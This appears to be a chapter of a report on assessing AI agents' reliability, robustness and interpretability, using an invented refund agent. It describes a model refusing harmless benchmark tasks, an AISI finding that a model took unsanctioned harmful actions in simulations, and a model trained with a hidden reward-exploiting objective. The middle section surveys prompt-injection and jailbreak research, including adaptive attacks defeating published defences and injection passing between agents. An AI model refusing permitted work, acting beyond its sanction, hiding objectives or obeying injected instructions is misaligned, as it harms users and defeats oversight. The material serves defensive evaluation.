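METR measures AI capability at a stated success rate. Its staff estimate how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert. They run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both figures refer to the time a human expert would need, not the time an agent can work unattended.

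The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. For GPT-5 they were 2 hours 17 minutes and about 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, they were about 14.5 hours and just over one hour. METR changed its task set between the two measurements, so the two models' figures are not strictly comparable. When the 50% horizon is the basis for saying that an agent can do a 14-hour task, the agent is expected to succeed at only about half of tasks that long.

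A refund agent has to succeed far more often than 80% of the time, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 99% horizon can be extrapolated from the 50% and 80% horizons, because METR's fitted curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length and those two points determine it. The result is about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and about nine seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, which would make the stronger model less reliable on short tasks. That is hard to believe, and it more likely means that the curve can't be extrapolated that far.

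Even the published horizons are uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model completed a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. The commenter also suggested that a few odd failures on tasks of less than a minute may have greatly lowered its 80% horizon.

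According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't complete, and METR now regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the results have also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

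### Whether more capability would be enough

Measuring reliability separately may become unnecessary if models keep getting more capable, because an agent that is always right is also consistent and can safely claim complete confidence. METR's results give this some support. The 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If they do, an agent's reliability on a task of fixed length should keep rising as its horizons lengthen.

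Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for perfectly accurate agents but think it has no practical force for any others. They point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the benchmarks harder. Two agents with equal accuracy can also fail in quite different ways, as the gift-card agent and the random agent do.

Accuracy limits inconsistency well before it reaches 100%, so the reply needs some qualification. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with mean success $a$ must have an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. At 90% accuracy this minimum is 0.64, the random agent's score. At 98%, the refund agent's accuracy, it is 0.92. Once an agent is that accurate on the requests it will get in use, a separate consistency score can add little.

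Accuracy doesn't measure how often severe failures happen. A refund agent that is 98% accurate could make no disclosures a year or 200. A more capable model also doesn't necessarily keep within its instructions more often. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra took one kind of harmful, unsanctioned action in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. The simulations were of cyber attacks, so the finding doesn't provide a rate for customer service, but it does mean that the retailer can't assume a better model will disclose less. If the retailer switched the refund agent to a model that made half as many wrong refunds, it would still need 300,000 tests without a disclosure, or a lookup tool that can't reach other customers' orders, before it could say that disclosures were within its limit.

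## Testing robustness to changed conditions and to attack

The refund agent got 2% of its 3,000 test cases wrong (all figures about the retailer are invented). That error rate applies to the kinds of request in the test, under the policy and tools in place at the time. After launch, the requests, policy and tools will change, and some customers will try to cheat. Robustness tests simulate these changes and attacks before launch to measure how well the agent still performs.

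### When the requests or the right answers change

If $x$ is a request and $y$ is the correct decision on it, covariate shift is a change in the mix of requests, $P(x)$, that leaves the correct decision on each request, $P(y \mid x)$, the same. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, which means that the correct decisions on some requests have changed.

Suppose a tenth of the test cases concerned discounted orders, and the agent got 11% of those wrong but only 1% of the others. Together that makes 2%. After a big sale, discounted orders might make up 40% of requests. The error rate would then be

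$$0.4 \times 11\% + 0.6 \times 1\% = 5\%$$

which is well over the retailer's 3% limit, even though the agent works exactly as before. The retailer can calculate this before the sale from results it already has, provided that someone recorded the errors for each type of order.

Old results are less useful for concept drift. If the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the right decision on a request made on day 20 changes from paying to refusing. Staff then have to correct the answer key for such cases before they rerun the agent. The retailer knows the date of its own policy change, but it gets no notice when dishonest customers learn that the agent readily accepts claims about missing parcels. A message that used to come mostly from honest people then starts to come from people who have the parcel.

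A popular example of concept drift is the home-buying business of Zillow, a property website. Zillow bought homes to resell, using forecasts of their prices some months later. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. House price growth had been unusually fast and then slowed, so a model trained on earlier sales could easily have made poor forecasts. Zillow itself blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices.

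That explanation is compatible with concept drift but doesn't prove it. The forecasts may always have been too uncertain for such a business. Zillow also had trouble renovating homes fast enough to resell them on schedule. And owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company whose forecasts are right on average across all homes will still overpay for the homes it buys. Confirming concept drift would require comparing forecast errors for similar homes before and after the market changed, because the size of the write-down doesn't show what caused it.

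### Rephrasing, broken tools and new formats

A perturbation test reruns the same cases after a change that should not affect the right answers. Rabanser and colleagues made three such changes. They had an AI model rewrite each task the way hurried people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made tools fail with errors such as timeouts and server errors. They also altered the format of the data, renaming fields and changing a departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For each change, they divided accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy to get the robustness ratio described earlier.

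The ratio is a poor guide for an agent that rarely fails. Suppose that hurried phrasing raises the refund agent's errors from 2% to 3.5%. Its accuracy falls from 98% to 96.5%, and the two ways of comparing the results look like this:

$$\frac{0.965}{0.980} \approx 0.985 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.035}{0.020} = 1.75$$

The agent's failures have risen by 75%, even though its robustness score is 0.985. If every customer wrote like that, the agent would make 7,000 wrong refunds a year instead of 4,000, at a cost of $420,000, and would exceed the 3% limit. An agent whose accuracy fell from 50% to 49.25% would also score 0.985, with only 1.5% more failures. The retailer should therefore report both failure rates instead of the ratio.

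A robustness test also needs enough cases to detect a rise in failures. If the failure rate rose from 2% to 3.5%, a test of 3,000 cases would have about 105 failures instead of 60, but the 130 airline runs of Rabanser and colleagues would have only about two more. Someone should also check that the rewritten messages keep their original meaning. "It arrived broken" and "it broke" look like paraphrases, but many refund policies treat them differently.

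Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but the effect of rephrasing varied widely. Most leading models performed almost as well on the airline tasks when the wording changed, but several did considerably worse on GAIA, a set of open-ended research questions. The team's explanation is that a booking system allows few valid sequences of actions, which limits the effect of a slight misreading, whereas on the open web a misreading can start a different search and the errors compound. If that is right, the refund agent, with its three tools and written policy, should behave more like the airline agents.

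The good results on tool faults are weaker evidence than they seem. The test injects a fault into 20% of tool calls. But according to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the software that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent encounters a lasting failure on only about 2% of its calls. On a task with ten calls, the chance of at least one lasting failure is 19%. An agent that gave up every time this happened would still score about 0.81.

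In chaos testing, engineers deliberately break parts of a system. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, advise insurers to carry out or require chaos testing where it applies, along with performance tests and red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. (Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance.) For the refund agent, the most useful fault to inject is a timeout on a payment that has already gone through, since a retry would pay the refund twice.

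### Attackers and their attempts

Rewriting messages at random shows how well an agent handles ordinary customers. An attacker keeps only the wording that works, so the agent's average performance on typical wordings is a poor guide to its performance under attack. To test for attacks, testers start from a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and how many tries they get. For the refund agent, one threat model is a logged-in customer who wants an undeserved refund or someone else's data, can write anything in the chat, sees only the replies and can come back every day. Another is an outsider who never uses the chat but can put text where the agent will read it, such as in a courier's delivery note.

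The first of these people would attempt a jailbreak, in which a user tries to make a model do what its designer has forbidden. The outsider would attempt an indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker's knowledge also matters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know everything about a model, including its internal parameters, from those who see the probabilities behind its outputs and those who, like the retailer's customers, see only the outputs.

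The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 3.2% figure counts attempts that participants never submitted for judging as failures. Of the 67,634 attempts they did submit, 12.8% succeeded.

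Even a low rate offers limited comfort, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

So an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

If attempts are not independent, an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding can be lower or higher than if they were. Suppose one attacker in 20 knows a method that works 20% of the time and the others know nothing useful. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts each, only about 5% of the attackers have succeeded. Repeating the same message to a system that always gives the same reply also doesn't improve the chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance the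 next time, and one who finds a working method can publish it.

Dziemian and colleagues found that, for every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. A constant chance of success per attempt would produce this pattern, but the totals combine hundreds of people, and a few skilled participants influenced them disproportionately. We therefore can't tell from the totals whether any one person's attempts were independent. Success on one model was also correlated with success on others. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, although participants may have inflated this figure by adapting attacks that had already worked elsewhere. The same attack could therefore succeed against two retailers in the same week even if they use different models.

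If one request in 1,000 were an attempt to obtain another customer's data, the refund agent would face 200 attempts a year. At a 1% success rate, two would succeed, which is the retailer's annual limit for disclosures. The 3,000 realistic cases would have contained about three such attempts, with only a 3% chance that any would succeed and reveal the problem. The competition's success rates may be too high to apply to the retailer, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, while the retailer's attackers know less. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, but the retailer's attackers can continue the conversation over several turns.

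### Guarantees against small changes

Some systems can be mathematically proven to resist every attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, a property called certified robustness. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019.

Imagine that the retailer uses an image classifier to sort photos of returned goods into damaged and undamaged. The software makes many copies of a photo, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all the copies and reports the majority answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. Now an attacker alters the original photo by a total distance $r$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This can lower the probability of the majority answer, but never below

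$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The majority answer survives as long as this value stays above one half, and it does so for every change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single value by up to 0.64 without affecting the answer. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, and an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each by only 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 levels. More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes photos harder to classify. The software has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, then by the rule of three $p$ is at least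 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so if the classifier calls a cracked vase undamaged, it will also give that wrong answer for any altered photo within the radius.

This kind of guarantee is hard to extend to language models because text has no comparable measure of distance. Adding "not" to a customer's message should change the decision, even though it is a much smaller edit than a complete rewording, which should not change it. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by deleting or replacing words at random, but the resulting guarantees cover only attacks that change a limited number of words, and an attacker who plants instructions in a delivery note can add as many words as will fit. Smoothing also relies on a majority vote, which works for two labels but not for free-form replies, and the retailer's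 agent can't issue a refund 1,000 times to find the most common outcome.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Without a guarantee of robustness, the evidence for it has to come from people or programs that try to break the system and fail. Their failure is stronger evidence if they used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works, or learns from its responses, and designs the attack to defeat it.

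Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Using several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 participants, the team achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

| Design | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
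|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark or repeat the trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks only) | 100% |
| Filters that screen text for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filters that screen text for attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the defence |

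Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. The rates in the table don't rank the defences, though, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used. The team also allowed itself large computing resources, to find out whether the defences could fail at all.

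An attacker with fewer resources does less damage but can still get past defences that stop fixed attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an automated attacker whose only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded, and gave it six rounds to improve. They tested ten defences on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and on a related benchmark. AgentDojo pairs harmless tasks with malicious ones in more than 900 combinations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo scores an attack by checking the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved. In the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6% of fixed attacks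 and 33.4% of adaptive ones.

The filters let attacks through and also made the agents less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Some low attack success rates also had little to do with the defence. The fixed attacks worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter would have looked excellent on that model.

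Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the user left more for the agent to decide. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific requests. This favours narrow agents. A refund agent that chooses between paying, refusing and passing a case to staff gives an attacker fewer decisions to influence than an assistant that does everything on a to-do list.

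Developers now put their own models through such tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes later rounds of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on. Organisers had repeated that competition several times by August 2026. The report also describes a three-week contest, co-sponsored by Reflection, that pays people for successful injections against agents in the software that customers use. This contest is closer to what a retailer needs, because a retailer will deploy a model together with tools, instructions and permissions.

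### Limiting what the agent can do

A filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, and attackers can look for one it misses. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will get through and limit what they can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025.

CaMeL splits an agent between two language models. One receives only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program setting out the steps. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, and extracts what the program needs, but it can't use any important tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call. If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes, text hidden in the notes might spoil the summary, but it can't add a second recipient,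 because the program was complete before either model read the notes.

The retailer can't simply copy this design, because it relies on the user being trustworthy, and the refund agent's user is the customer, who may be the attacker. The retailer would have to write the program itself, with steps to look up the customer's order, compare it with the policy, and then pay, refuse or hand over the case. It would also have to treat everything the customer writes as untrusted data.

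Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Using an adapted version of AgentDojo, they ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but the team warns that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. The same caution applies to CaMeL's 0.2%, although its protection comes from the order of its steps, so rewording an attack shouldn't defeat it. In line with this, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of their ten defences.

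In every attack that still succeeded, one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction from its own user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that groups of agents are generally vulnerable to this even if each agent is secure by itself. When they made the agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded. One of the team, Ilia Shumailov, helped design CaMeL, so the criticism comes from someone with an interest in its success. A retailer that adds a second agent to check the first faces the same risk, because the checker will read whatever the first agent forwards.

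Attacks can also feed an agent false information instead of instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL without its security rules reduced the success rate of such attacks only from 49.1% to 25.0%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without those rules, so the low success rates they reported apply to attacks that try to change an agent's plan. The retailer still needs limits on what the plan can do, such as the payment tool's $500 cap. No software design can stop a customer from lying about a damaged item.

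Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of their five models. On a separate set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points, but 13.4 for the two strongest models. Differences between models probably explain part of the disagreement, since weaker models are worse at planning every step in advance. Performance on refunds should fall less than on most work, because refunds nearly always follow the same steps.

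The retailer can also protect itself without adopting CaMeL. Leung and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb, which says that an agent is open to exploitation if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The refund agent has all three. It needs to read customers' messages and reply to them, but the retailer can restrict its lookup tool, as discussed earlier, so that it can't access other customers' data. Leung and colleagues conclude that this kind of weakness calls for "controls before coverage".

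### How robustness tests mislead

A fixed set of attacks loses value as a test once developers know it, because they can train or tune a defence to stop those attacks. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Models may also recognise a benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo, and suspect that it associated the setting with attacks. An agent that refuses to work is hard to hijack, so its attack success rate will look good. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends reporting task performance alongside attack results, as well as the versions, the permissions and what the system does and doesn't trust.

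Testing with weak attackers can also make a defence look safer than it is, even when the attacks are new. The filter PIGuard let through 28% of Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks and 71% of Nasr and colleagues'. The agents and tasks differed, but so did the information available to the attackers. Nasr and colleagues' program received the filter's rating of how suspicious each attempt was, while Ma and colleagues' did not. Human attackers can be stronger still. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while their human participants collectively succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the people, since there were hundreds of them against one program, but a retailer open to the public also faces hundreds of people. A supplier who reports no successful attacks should say who tried, for how long and with what information.

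The choice of judge can affect measured results as much as the attack does. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark for indirect prompt injection, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when an AI model judges the results and 15.4% under a rule-based check. For GPT-4o-mini, attacks lowered the share of tasks completed from 77.5% to 62.6% according to the AI judge. Executable tests put the share at only 37.5% before any attack, so changing the judge lowered the measured share more than the attacks did. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) compares two judges over 14,560 runs of one agent system. Their rates of complete success were close, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. For the retailer, partial compliance might mean that the agent looked up a stranger's order but didn't send it.

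Tests of ordinary change are often too narrow. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests omit some changes, including new versions of a tool's interface and shifting document layouts. They also tested each change separately, whereas real changes tend to occur together. During the retailer's sale, discounted orders increase while customers type in a hurry. The change in orders alone would raise the agent's error rate to 5%, and hurried phrasing alone would multiply the rate by 1.75. If the two effects multiply, the agent will get 8.75% of requests wrong, almost three times its limit. The effects may combine differently, and the retailer can find out only by testing discounted orders with hurried messages.

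## Establishing what can be understood about a system's decisions

Tests can show that the refund agent makes more mistakes on hurried messages about discounted orders, but not why it makes them. Suppose a customer asks for $60 back on a vase that arrived cracked 20 days ago, and the agent refuses, although the refund policy allows claims for 30 days. This case is invented, as are all the figures about the retailer. Four people might want to know why the agent refused, and they need different answers.

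| Who asks | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What fault caused this, and what else does it affect? | A cause that engineers can fix, and a pattern across many requests |
| Auditor | Is it true, as the retailer claims, that the agent applies only the current policy? | Evidence about the whole operating envelope |
| Customer | Why did I lose, and what could I show to change that? | Reasons that the customer can dispute |
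| Claims investigator | Did the loss come from a cause that the insurance covers? | The cause of this refusal, in the system as it stood that day |

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish global interpretability, knowing a system's general patterns, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision. An auditor needs global interpretability, while a customer needs local interpretability. Needs also vary with expertise and available time. For example, an employee on the phone with a customer has a minute, while an investigator may have weeks.

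Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations when a system's specification is incomplete, which they distinguish from uncertainty. The interval around the agent's 2% error rate expresses uncertainty, and more tests would narrow it. But if the agent is harsher on customers who write poor English, and the retailer's markers never look for that, more tests of the same kind won't reveal it, though an explanation might.

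Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which is an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision afterwards without necessarily showing the mechanism. People's accounts of their own choices are post-hoc in this sense. Lipton wants anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to say which meaning they intend, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to say what it is for and show that it works. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, the reasons must be capable of being proved wrong, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. "You claimed after the return period" meets this standard because the customer can produce the delivery date. "Our system detected unusual activity" does not. (A later section covers the legal right to an explanation.)

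### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to understand a model is to read it. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has its own meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it always reaches the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these three categories and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them.

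A decision tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 16 outcomes, while one with 20 levels can have more than a million. A customer could still follow the 20 questions that led to one refusal, but no auditor could read the whole tree. Lipton argues that trees, linear models and lists of rules are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

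Inspecting a model can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so the predictions would have counted as correct in a test on past patients. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, it would have withheld the care that kept patients with asthma alive.

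People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a readable model. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Seeing how a model works does not always help people catch its mistakes either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes experiments in which 3,800 participants used models that predicted apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much to take in.

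The refund agent's language model has far too many weights for anyone to read, but the retailer can still make part of the decision readable. The language model could extract the facts from the customer's message (which item, what damage), and a short written rule could then compare them with the order record and decide. If the language model recorded "cracked" as "unwanted", the mistake would appear in the list of extracted facts, where staff and the customer could correct it. The next section covers whether readable models lose accuracy.

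### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributes.

Suppose the retailer adds a small model that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk that it is false, and staff review any claim that scores 20 or more. One customer has made four earlier claims this year, wants a refund on an item that cost over $300, and changed the delivery address after ordering. The model gives these scores when it has only some of the facts:

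| Facts available | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Claims | 28 |
| Price | 16 |
| Address | 10 |
| Claims and price | 34 |
| Claims and address | 40 |
| Price and address | 16 |
| All three | 46 |

The three facts together raise the score by 36 points. To divide these points among the facts, we add the facts one at a time in every possible order and record how much each one raises the score.

| Order of adding the facts | Claims | Price | Address |
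|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, price, address | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Claims, address, price | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Price, claims, address | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Price, address, claims | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Address, claims, price | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Address, price, claims | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **24** | **6** | **6** |

In general, if $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the set of facts $S$, and there are $n$ facts in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of fact $i$ is

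$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The values always add up to the total change, here 24 + 6 + 6 = 36. But price and address get the same value even though they work differently. Price adds 6 points whatever else is known, while a changed address adds nothing unless the customer has also made many claims.

Shapley values can also mislead someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the four earlier claims belong to another customer with the same name. Subtracting their Shapley value from 46 suggests a score of 22, which would still send the claim to staff. But the model gives 16 without them, so the claim would have avoided review. Because the Shapley value is an average over six orders, a customer who wants to know what would have changed the outcome needs the model rerun with the correct facts.

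The first table also depends on a choice about what the model does when a fact is missing. Software usually fills the gap with values from other customers, which can produce combinations that no real customer has. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to exploit this by building classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial cases that explanation software generates, so the explanations didn't reveal the bias. Three facts need eight scores and 20 facts need over a million, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

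A common alternative for images is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that the map describes the model only at that exact image, and that changing one pixel can produce a very different map.

### Testing an attribution

A removal test deletes the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest and checks whether the output changes more than it does after random deletions. But the output may change simply because a message with half its words missing is unlike anything the model normally receives. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by retraining image classifiers after each deletion, and found that several popular methods did no better than random choice. Since the retailer rents its model and can't retrain it, it can instead replace an input with a realistic alternative, such as a delivery date of 40 days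 ago instead of 20.

Another test damages the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model's decisions should change too. Maps from simple gradients did change, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers became random and still showed the outlines of objects. An edge detector, which has learned nothing, produces similar pictures. People who found these maps convincing were seeing the object's outline, not the model's reasons. A map that fails this test can't be relied on to explain the model's decisions, though passing doesn't prove that a map is right.

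Assessors can also check whether several methods agree. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Methods can disagree even when every calculation is correct, as the example above shows. Removing one fact at a time from the full set lowers the score by 30 points for claims, 6 for price and 12 for address. By this measure, address matters twice as much as price, but the two have equal Shapley values. The results differ because a Shapley value averages a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added, while removing a fact from the full set measures its effect only when all the others are present.

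For many purposes the most useful test is whether an explanation helps people predict the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider experiments with real users doing the real task the strongest evidence, followed by simpler tasks with ordinary people, and then formal measures such as the number of rules. Formal measures need no human participants, but they are only as good as the evidence that they track understanding.

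The retailer should test staff on the 60 failed cases and 60 successful ones, in random order. Across all requests, someone who always predicts that the agent will follow the policy would be right 98% of the time without any explanation, but on this balanced set they would score 50%. If staff without the explanations score 52% and staff with them score 75%, the explanations help staff predict when the agent will fail. If both groups score about the same, the explanations may still reassure staff, but the retailer shouldn't count them as a safeguard.

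### Looking inside the network

Attribution relates a network's outputs to its inputs without describing the computation in between. Researchers try to work out that computation by analysing the network's internal representations.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether examining a model's internals helps to expose a hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that developers use to train such models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams also searched the training data, so their success may not be due to analysis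 of the internals alone. Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the experiment suggests that an auditor's access affects what the auditor can find.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a newer method, the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that a series of layers updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into a score for every token the model could write next. Vectors in the middle layers cannot be read this way directly. The lens estimates which words a middle-layer vector tends to make the model write, either immediately or later.

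To build it, the researchers measure how a tiny change to the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The output is a ranked list of words. The averaging filters out effects that depend on one particular text.

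When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The word could have been a by-product with no effect on the answer, so the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the vectors with the one for "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is much better evidence than a list of plausible words, because it shows that the component affects the answer.

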